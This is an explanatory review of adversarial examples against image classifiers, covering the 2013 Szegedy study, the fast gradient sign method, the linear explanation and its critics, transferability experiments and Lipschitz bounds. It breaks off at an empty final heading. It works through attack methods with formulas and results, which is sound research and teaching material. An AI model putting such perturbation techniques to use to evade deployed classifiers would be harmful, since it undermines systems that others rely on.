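# Adversarial examples as a threat model: the linear explanation, its critics, and definitions of robustness

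## Adversarial examples and the 2013 study that found them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For example, if an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a dog, an attacker can make it label the photograph an ostrich with carefully chosen pixel changes too small for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that this works on deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most modern image recognition. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

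The finding was puzzling because these networks do very well on new photographs. If a network can tell dogs from ostriches, it is hard to see why a change that leaves the dog looking exactly the same should affect its answer. Researchers have proposed many explanations, but *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of the field, found none that everyone accepts.

### Images, losses and distances

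To a computer, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1, or equivalently a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs three numbers per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

A classifier is a function f that takes such a list, x, and returns a label. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer gives a probability for every class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the label changes.

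Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 if the correct label gets 90% and about 4.6 if it gets 1%. Training calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves the weights to reduce it. An attacker can use the same calculus to find how the loss would change if each pixel moved a little, holding the weights fixed. The result, called the input gradient, has one number per pixel and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

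Saying that an input was changed "slightly" requires a way to measure the change. Let η be the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original. Suppose an image has only two pixels, both at 0.50, and an attacker changes them to 0.53 and 0.46. Then η = (0.03, −0.04). Its max norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value, here 0.04. Its Euclidean norm, written ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The two norms are close here, but with many pixels they can differ greatly, so a perturbation can be tiny by one measure and quite large by the other. For example, changing all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

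A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or none, beyond perhaps being able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. NIST concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong but defends them as a way to test a system against the worst adversary. Work on images usually allows any perturbation up to some size ε, the perturbation budget, measured in one of the two norms.

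### Attacks on classifiers before 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than the deep-learning literature about them. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, complained that many papers date the field from 2014. They traced it to work on spam ten years earlier. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for every change to a message and looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that get it through. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94. When the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called unrealistic and dropped. The closest forerunner of the 2013 study of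 deep networks appeared in the same year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Their attack then used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score, moving the input back whenever it exceeded a maximum distance from the original. They altered a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier labelled it "7", and got malicious PDF files past a linear detector with as few as five to ten added keywords. The plain version of the attack was less effective against neural networks, because their score was nearly flat around most of the malicious files and the search had almost no gradient to follow.

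Szegedy's group found invisible changes to images that fooled the networks then winning image-recognition competitions, whereas Biggio and colleagues did not require their changes to be invisible.

### The search for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues reported two oddities of neural networks. One concerned the meaning of individual units inside a network and has no bearing here. The other came out of a search problem. Start from a correctly classified image x, pick a wrong label l, and find the shortest step that makes the network answer l:

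minimise ‖η‖₂ subject to f(x + η) = l and x + η ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The last condition keeps the result a legal image, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white.

The condition f(x + η) = l is hard to work with, because labels jump from one to the next and give no slope to follow. The researchers replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖η‖₂ + loss(x + η, l) subject to x + η ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

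The loss here is computed for the wrong label, l, so it falls as the network gives l more probability. The constant c sets how heavily distance is penalized. If c is very large, leaving the input unchanged minimizes the objective, and the attack fails. If c is very small, the search reaches l but changes the input more than necessary. The best value is the largest c at which the attack still succeeds. The paper specifies the "minimum c", which would be right if the constant multiplied the loss term instead, as it does in Tabacof and Valle's *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015). Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), restate the aim more safely, as a line search for whichever constant gives an adversarial example at minimum distance.

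For each trial value of c, Szegedy's group solved the inner problem with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the objective function curves. Finding a single adversarial example therefore took a series of optimisations, each with many passes through the network. The group already saw that training on adversarial examples could help a model. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, this search took too much computation for such training to be practical at the time.

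The loss surface of a neural network has many local minima, so the search is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. Each distance in the paper is therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, and a better search could only make the networks look more fragile.

The researchers attacked three kinds of network. The first were small models for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The second was AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes and won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The third was QuocNet, which had learned its features without labels from about ten million YouTube images, with a classifier on top that separated cars from everything else. In all three settings, the search found an adversarial example for every image the researchers tried, and a person could hardly tell it from the original. AlexNet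 labelled all of its printed adversarial examples "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The researchers had drawn these examples at random, with no selection afterwards.

### Random noise as a control

MNIST was small enough for careful measurement. The paper defines the "distortion" of a perturbation as its root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σηᵢ²/n). This is the Euclidean norm divided by √n, which is 28 for MNIST.

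An average distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. At that level, a typical pixel changed by about 6% of the range from black to white, and the whole perturbation had a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

To check whether any disturbance of that size would cause the same errors, the researchers also added Gaussian noise, drawing an independent random amount for each pixel. Noise of standard deviation 0.1, which is larger than the adversarial distortion for all but one of the MNIST models, caused almost no errors in the two networks built from sigmoid units (units with an S-shaped response). Noise of standard deviation 1, about sixteen times the adversarial distortion and as large as the entire grey scale, still left 51% of digits correctly labelled, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

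So the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its length. Noise does so little because a random direction in hundreds of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one direction that raises the loss. But noise is a slightly unfair control, because the attack fits each perturbation to one image and one network, while noise is fitted to neither. A stricter control would use perturbations fitted just as carefully, but to a different network from the one being tested.

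### Transfer between networks

The researchers also split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three sigmoid networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half. A had two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. Network C had the same layout as A but learned from the second half, so A and C had no training images in common. The researchers then made adversarial versions of the test images for each network and tested them on the other two. They repeated the test after enlarging each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction.

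| Change to the test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Made for A (distortion 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
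| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, A's perturbations raise C's error only to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% under noise of about the same size, so the great majority of these adversarial examples do not transfer. The search stops as soon as it crosses A's decision boundary, so C still classifies the same image correctly if its own boundary lies slightly further out.

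The enlarged perturbations are stronger evidence. They make C misclassify 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for noise of equal size. The direction that the search found in A also leads out of the correct class in C, which was trained on entirely different images, so the effect cannot be an accident of A's weights or training sample.

Sharing training data also seems to have mattered more than sharing a layout. A's enlarged perturbations fooled B, which had the same data but a different layout, 98% of the time. They fooled C, which had the same layout but different data, less than half as often. This ranking deserves little weight because it comes from one data set and three small networks. Even the networks that shared no training images had much in common, because both halves of the data came from the same collection and posed the same task.

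### Layer-by-layer bounds on instability

To find where the instability might come from, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much each layer could stretch a small difference between two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a layer φₖ is the smallest number Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + η)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖η‖ for every x and η.

An upper bound on this number is easy to find for the layers of AlexNet, which compute max(0, Wx + b). The constants b cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, and replacing negative values with zero never moves two outputs further apart. Lₖ is therefore at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants.

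For AlexNet's five convolutional layers the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, about 790,000, is an upper bound on how much the network can magnify a perturbation. It does not show that AlexNet magnifies small perturbations several hundred thousand times, or that this is why adversarial examples exist.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" stresses that a large upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant does not prove that adversarial examples exist. If the constant is at most L and the top class leads the runner-up by m in the final scores, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below m/(√2·L) can change the label. A small L would therefore guarantee some robustness. When L is large, the guarantee covers only perturbations too small to matter, but this does not show that any larger perturbation would change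 the label.

A two-dimensional example shows how loose the product bound can be. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a constant of 10 and the product bound is 100. Together, the layers leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only when the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after the nonlinearity, with the direction the next layer stretches most.

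Real networks seem to fall well short of that alignment. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), which credits the 2013 paper with the first such bound for a neural network, proves that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with two layers. It also analyses an idealised case in which one direction dominates each layer and these directions are unrelated from layer to layer. In that case, each nonlinear layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π, so the bound for a network with five linear layers is roughly 100 times too high. For AlexNet's convolutional layers, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a product bound of 2,510, while the largest stretching factor measured around any of 500 ImageNet images was 1.44. The gap is more than a thousandfold, although images outside the sample could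 have larger stretching factors.

Cosma Shalizi raised a further difficulty in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. The Lipschitz constant is a global property that describes the worst case over all possible inputs, while adversarial examples depend on the network's local behavior around ordinary images. Even the exact constant would not explain why nearly every test image has an adversarial example close by.

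### The pockets hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues ended their paper with a guess about how inputs that look just like the test images can defeat a network that generalises well. They suggested that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but are also dense, "much like the rational numbers", so one lies near virtually every test image. Elsewhere they called them "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit.

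The comparison with the rationals shows how a set can be everywhere and still never turn up by chance. There is a fraction between any two points on a line, however close together they are, but a number drawn at random from the line has zero probability of being a fraction. The guess that adversarial examples have low probability also fits the noise results.

The claim that adversarial examples form a dense set cannot be literally true. A dense set has members in every ball, however small. But the output probabilities of these networks vary continuously with the input, so if the correct class leads by a clear margin at some image, it also leads throughout a small ball around that image, and that ball contains no adversarial examples. "Dense" can only mean, more loosely, that an adversarial input lies within a short distance of almost every image.

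Experiments have found evidence against the looser version's suggestion that adversarial inputs are isolated points or thin slivers. Gu and Rigazio, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), concluded that these "blind spots" are relatively large in volume and locally continuous. Tabacof and Valle tested this more directly. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and added random noise of many strengths to each image, a hundred times per strength. Slight noise would be enough to remove the wrong label from an isolated point, but these images needed noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to leave the adversarial region. The correctly classified originals withstood even more noise. The adversarial regions therefore have some thickness, though less than the regions around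 ordinary images.

*Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that can be added to more than a hundred different images at once, sending each to a separately chosen wrong class. This would be impossible if the network had only a few class regions around each image. Using what it calls a simple toy theory, the paper estimates that there are around 10¹⁰⁰ such regions, though even the exponent is only an order of magnitude. If the estimate is anywhere near right, it partly revives the 2013 guess that adversarial examples are densely scattered like the rational numbers, although these regions have volume and the set of rational numbers does not.

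The idea of pockets described where adversarial inputs lie but did not explain why training should produce them. The transfer results are harder to explain. If pockets were scattered through input space like fractions along a line, two networks trained on entirely different images would not be expected to have them in the same places, and A's enlarged perturbations should have done little more to C than noise did. The paper, including its Lipschitz analysis, leaves this unexplained. One clue was that softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers, was also vulnerable in the MNIST experiments. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy followed up on that clue a year later and proposed instead that neural networks fail because they behave too much like linear functions.

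## The linear explanation of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the primary cause of adversarial examples is the linearity of neural networks. They reasoned that in a weighted sum with enough inputs, many tiny changes can add up to one large change, and that neural networks resemble weighted sums closely enough to have the same weakness. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

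### Tiny changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get its activation, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Its label depends on whether the activation is above or below a threshold. Adding a perturbation η to an image x changes the activation by w·η, whatever the image is.

Suppose the attacker may change every input value by at most ε. The i-th input can then contribute at most ε|wᵢ| to the change, and it contributes exactly that much if it moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The best perturbation is therefore η = ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces every weight by +1 or −1. (The paper prints η = sign(w), but its next step includes the missing ε.) The activation rises by

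w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. Flipping every sign in η lowers the activation by the same amount.

An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. If the weights have an average magnitude of m = 0.05 and the budget is ε = 0.25, each pixel changes the activation by only 0.0125 on average, but the total change is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, turns an activation a into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). An activation of 5 means 99.3% confidence in one class. Subtracting 9.8 lowers the activation to −4.8 and the confidence to 0.8%. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical total would be about 0.35.

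The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of inputs, n, while its max norm stays at ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds only to the pattern that lines up with its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger.

They motivated the argument with the precision of digital images. Many images store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier should ignore changes too small for the file to record. The model above would largely do so, since its activation moves by only 0.15 at ε = 1/255. With the same average weight, a photograph with 150,528 inputs would give a change of about 30. The argument is therefore much stronger for large images, provided that the average weight does not shrink as the number of inputs grows. This is an assumption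 about what training produces and does not follow from the algebra.

The prediction holds up well for a truly linear model. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of them wrong when they were perturbed with ε = 0.25. The perturbation is a pattern of plus and minus signs that a person would not connect with the difference between a 3 and a 7. The argument also explains why softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for more than two classes, was vulnerable in the 2013 study.

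### Why deep networks might behave like linear models

Training propagates gradients backwards through the layers, and each unit multiplies the gradient it receives by the slope of its own response curve. Where the curve is flat, the unit passes back almost no gradient, so the layers below learn very little through it. Designers therefore prefer units whose response is linear over a wide range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that the features that make many neural networks easy to train also make them close to linear. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes max(0, z), so its slope is 1 whenever its input is positive. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An LSTM, a network for sequences such as text, carries information forward in a memory cell that it updates largely by addition. The older sigmoid unit flattens at both ends, but engineers tune sigmoid networks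 carefully so that the units operate mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle.

A network of ReLU or maxout units is exactly linear in patches. Within a patch, no unit switches from one of its linear pieces to another, so the whole network computes one weighted sum plus a constant. The weights differ between patches. If a single patch covered all inputs, the network could do no more than softmax regression. The hypothesis must therefore be that, over the range an attacker needs, the network stays close enough to a single linear function for an attack on that function to work.

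### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector w for the attacker to copy, but its input gradient can play the same role. Write J(x) for the loss on an image x with its correct label, and g for the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η.

The right-hand side is linear in η, so the dot-product argument applies with g in place of w. The perturbation that raises this approximate loss the most is

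η = ε sign(g),

and the predicted rise is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient once, with a single backward pass through the network, and takes a single step, which makes FGSM far cheaper than the 2013 search.

For three inputs with gradient (3, −0.2, 0.01) and a max-norm budget of ε = 0.1, FGSM gives the perturbation η = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.3 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.321. The third input moves as far as the first, although it contributes almost nothing to the rise, because the max norm is the size of the largest change and moving the third input by 0.1 doesn't increase it. With a Euclidean budget, the best step would instead point along the gradient.

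*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports these results for ordinary, undefended models. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Images | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
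| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The MNIST changes are easy to see, though the digits stay legible. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 with FGSM gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 7, about four times the average for the slower 2013 search. On CIFAR-10, the budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values after preprocessing.

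The best-known picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows the attack on GoogLeNet, a large network trained on the ImageNet photographs. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the perturbation alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. An ε of 0.007 is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a short article on common misconceptions, Goodfellow adds that the change does not alter the 8-bit version of the picture that the researchers published. The attack worked on the more precise numbers fed to the network, so saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would have erased the change.

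### How much a successful single step proves

FGSM would do badly if the loss curved so sharply that the gradient at an image couldn't be used to predict the loss a distance ε away. Its success on nearly nine out of ten MNIST images is therefore good evidence that the gradient stays informative over that distance. It doesn't show that the network is linear there, because the loss may flatten or steepen along the way and the attack still works as long as the loss ends high enough.

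The success of FGSM is weak evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples. Linearity explains why one step is enough to find an adversarial example, but a more curved network might still have examples that only a slower search would find. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.03. A single FGSM step fooled it 66.68% of the time, and repeated small steps fooled it 99.96% of the time. For about a third of the images, an adversarial example lay within the budget but the single step missed it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the linear theory foundational but say that it does not readily explain why repeated steps work better. They also report that researchers still have no consensus on why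 adversarial examples exist. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions lie on different linear pieces of the network, which means the network is not linear between them.

The strongest later support for the linear account comes from mathematics. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer and random weights, whose answer is the sign of a single output number. They scaled inputs with d values to have length √d. With high probability, three things then hold:

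- the output at a given input is of ordinary size, around 1;
- the length of its gradient is also around 1;
- the gradient changes very slowly, by an amount of order 1/√d (ignoring logarithmic factors) for each unit of distance.

If an attacker moves against the gradient, the output therefore falls at a nearly constant rate and crosses zero after a distance of order 1. Up to constants, that distance is only about 1/28 of the input's length for an MNIST-sized input and 1/388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. This form of the argument needs smooth units, but Bubeck and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks by a different method. They presented their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis.

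The first proofs did not cover networks whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Montanari and Wu (2022) removed that limit in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step of about the same relative length also flips the output of random convolutional networks. Their theorem requires a constant number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

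These theorems are about networks before training. An untrained network has no correct answers yet, so "adversarial example" here means only a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output. The proofs show that near-linearity in many dimensions is enough to make a network fragile, even without training data. They do not establish whether trained networks are fragile for the same reason. Bubeck and colleagues point to one clear gap between the theorems and trained networks: adversarial training can produce networks that largely withstand attacks using a single gradient step but are still fooled by attacks using many.

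### Straight lines and broad regions

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also examined linearity directly. They moved one MNIST image of a 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and plotted the maxout network's score for each of the ten digits (the numbers from which the last layer computes its probabilities). The scores changed in conspicuously straight segments as ε varied. Beyond a certain ε, the network stayed wrong over a wide range, and its predictions became increasingly extreme. Goodfellow describes a similar plot for a picture of a car, with the perturbation scaled from −10 to 10.

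Some of that straightness was inevitable. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the plot could hardly have shown anything but straight segments. The far ends also had to be straight. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ray from the origin eventually enters one linear piece of a ReLU network and never leaves it. This is because finitely many convex pieces cover the whole space, and the same argument applies to a line through an image. The informative part of the plot is the short stretch near the original image, and the 2014 paper's evidence there comes from one image of a digit.

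The plot is better evidence about where the errors lie. Under the linear account, any perturbation that is long enough and has a positive dot product with the gradient should cause an error, so the errors should fill broad regions rather than the scattered pockets suggested in 2013. Along the plotted line, the errors did form one long continuous stretch, which agrees with Tabacof and Valle's noise tests.

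*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how broad the regions are by counting the perpendicular directions that lead to an error. If the loss is linear and a step along the gradient needs only a fraction α of the budget to cross the decision boundary, then as many as 1/α² mutually perpendicular steps, each using the whole budget, can also cross it. When α is one fifth, that is 25 directions. For a fully connected MNIST network and a Euclidean budget of 5, the paper found an average of 44 directions per image, and random mixtures of them, at the same length, fooled the network 99% of the time. For a convolutional network, the average was 15 and random mixtures worked 80% of the time. A budget of 5 is about three times the average length in the 2013 search, so these counts describe fairly large perturbations, but isolated pockets could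 not produce dozens of independent directions whose mixtures nearly all work.

### Attempts to find a model that resists

If linearity is the cause, a model that is far from linear should behave differently. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares the input with a stored centre for each class and whose confidence falls quickly as the distance from that centre grows. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made it misclassify 55.4% of the images. But its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images and 97.6% for the maxout network's wrong answers.

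The paper describes RBF networks as "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. This immunity is limited, since the network still got more than half the images wrong. FGSM also relies on a straight-line approximation, so it may be a poor attack on a strongly curved model, and the paper reports no stronger attack. The linear account predicts the difference in confidence between the RBF and maxout networks, but the two also differ in many other ways. Goodfellow later wrote that every model tested so far had adversarial examples, including nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the closest stored example and has no trained weights.

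The researchers also tested two rival explanations. One was that each network has random quirks that averaging several networks would remove. They trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights, the order of the training images and the units temporarily switched off during training. When FGSM attacked the average of all twelve, the average's error was 91.1%. When it attacked only one member, the average's error was still 87.9%. Because the attack on one network did almost as much damage as the attack on all twelve, quirks of a single training run cannot be the main problem. The twelve shared a design and training images, so the test cannot exclude weaknesses that come from either.

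The other idea was that a generative model would be confident only on realistic inputs, because it learns what the images look like and not just how to separate the classes. The researchers tested this with a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that classifies clean MNIST digits with 0.88% error. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error to 97.5%. They concluded that being generative is not enough by itself, but left open whether some other kind of generative training might help.

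Both results rule out rival explanations without testing the linear one. If the training data were the cause of adversarial examples, for instance, averaging twelve networks trained on the same images would also give little protection.

### Confident answers on noise

A linear score is unbounded. If one class's score rises faster than the others in some direction, the model becomes more confident the further the input moves that way, even when nothing recognisable is left. The linear account therefore also predicts confident errors on "rubbish" inputs, which belong to no class.

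Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy drew 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each pixel, and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit more than 50% probability. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression erred on 59.8%, with a confidence of 70.8%. An RBF network made no errors. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network erred on 93.4% of 1,000 noise samples. About half of these errors were labelled "frog" and none "airplane".

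Making a network assign noise to a chosen class was also easy. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had used tens of thousands of generations of evolutionary search to produce "fooling images" for particular classes. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from a noise sample towards a chosen class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

The RBF result fits the prediction well. The comparison between the other two models fits less well, because softmax regression is exactly linear but gave far fewer confident answers than the maxout network. How steeply the scores change matters as well as how linear they are, and a deep network's scores can change much more steeply.

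Hein and colleagues proved the prediction for ReLU networks. Under a mild condition on the network's weights, its confidence in some class approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number. This happens because the scaled input eventually stays in one linear piece of the network, where the class scores grow at different rates and the gap between the highest and the rest widens without limit. By contrast, they proved that RBF networks give every class almost the same probability far from the training data.

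Hein and colleagues note that their theorem is restricted for images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot grow without limit. The Gaussian noise used in 2014 also fell outside this range, since about half of its values were negative.

Salvatore and colleagues started from random images with legal pixel values and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 90% probability to a chosen class. By a standard measure based on how evenly variance is spread across dimensions, the resulting images varied appreciably in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of one class varied in about 10. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, gave a similar result, and a caption of random letters worked as well as "a photo of a bedroom". Because every search began from a different noise image, the high count mostly shows that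 high-confidence regions can be reached from almost anywhere and that the searches do not converge on similar images. So the problem with rubbish inputs persists in much newer networks and with legal images. Salvatore and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that every image lies close to every class because the class regions fill nearly all of the space.

### Why one example fools several networks

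The most ambitious part of the 2014 paper is its account of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Half of that account is that adversarial examples occupy broad regions. If a perturbation only needs to point in roughly the right direction and be large enough, a second network with a similar gradient will probably fail on the same example. This fits the 2013 experiment, in which enlarged perturbations transferred much more often.

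But the fooled networks also tend to give the same wrong answer. To explain this, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. Because learning generalises, different halves of a data set produce much the same linear classifier, so even networks with no training images in common would share its mistakes.

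Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested the linear explanation with FGSM examples that had fooled a deep maxout network. Softmax regression gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and a shallow RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Those figures partly reflect how often each model was fooled. Among images that both models being compared misclassified, softmax regression matched the maxout network's answer 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

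Two models choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so 84.6% is striking, and the linear model's rate is higher than the RBF network's, as predicted. The RBF network's rate is harder to explain, since 54.3% is also far above chance. It agreed with softmax regression at almost the same rate, 53.6%, and the researchers inferred that the RBF network has a strong linear component too. But the models may agree simply because some digits look alike, and any reasonable classifier that fails on a damaged 4 may well call it a 9. The researchers wrote that their hypothesis explains "a significant proportion" of the shared mistakes, but not all of them.

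Tramèr and colleagues later found that very different models are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. They took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted test digits along the difference between the two. This perturbation uses no information about any model. At a Euclidean length of 4, it cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected deep network. A convolutional network lost less accuracy, falling from 99.9% to 76%.

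They also built a case where transfer fails by altering two central pixels to have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern because neither pixel alone identifies the digit, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and use the sign of the product. Both models were still easy to fool with small perturbations, but the perturbation that fooled one did not fool the other. Transfer therefore depends on models learning similar things from the data, and is not guaranteed just because both are vulnerable.

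*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported evidence against the linear explanation for networks that classify large photographs. It compared five ImageNet networks on 100 images. Adversarial examples optimised against one network fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the images, but the input gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. If all five networks resembled one linear classifier, their gradients should have pointed in similar directions. Liu and colleagues therefore concluded that the linear explanation does not hold for these models. When they optimised examples to produce a particular wrong label, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time.

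However, gradients that look almost perpendicular could still be far more aligned than chance would predict, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.003. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' decision boundaries lined up closely in a two-dimensional slice around an example image. The networks may share the position of their boundaries more than the direction of their gradients at the image.

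Guo and colleagues made the attacker's network more linear by removing the ReLUs from the last part of a CIFAR-10 network, then trained it further to recover its accuracy. At the best point in that training, FGSM examples made on the altered network fooled a different network 55.38% of the time, compared with 39.52% for those made on the original. For examples made with repeated steps, the rate rose from 64.32% to 91.36%. Before the extra training, when the altered network classified poorly, its FGSM examples transferred worse than the original's. Guo and colleagues called the hypothesis "partially verified". Their result suggests that different networks are likely to share the more linear part of what they learn, which is a much weaker claim than that they all resemble one linear classifier.

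### Ease of training and resistance to attack

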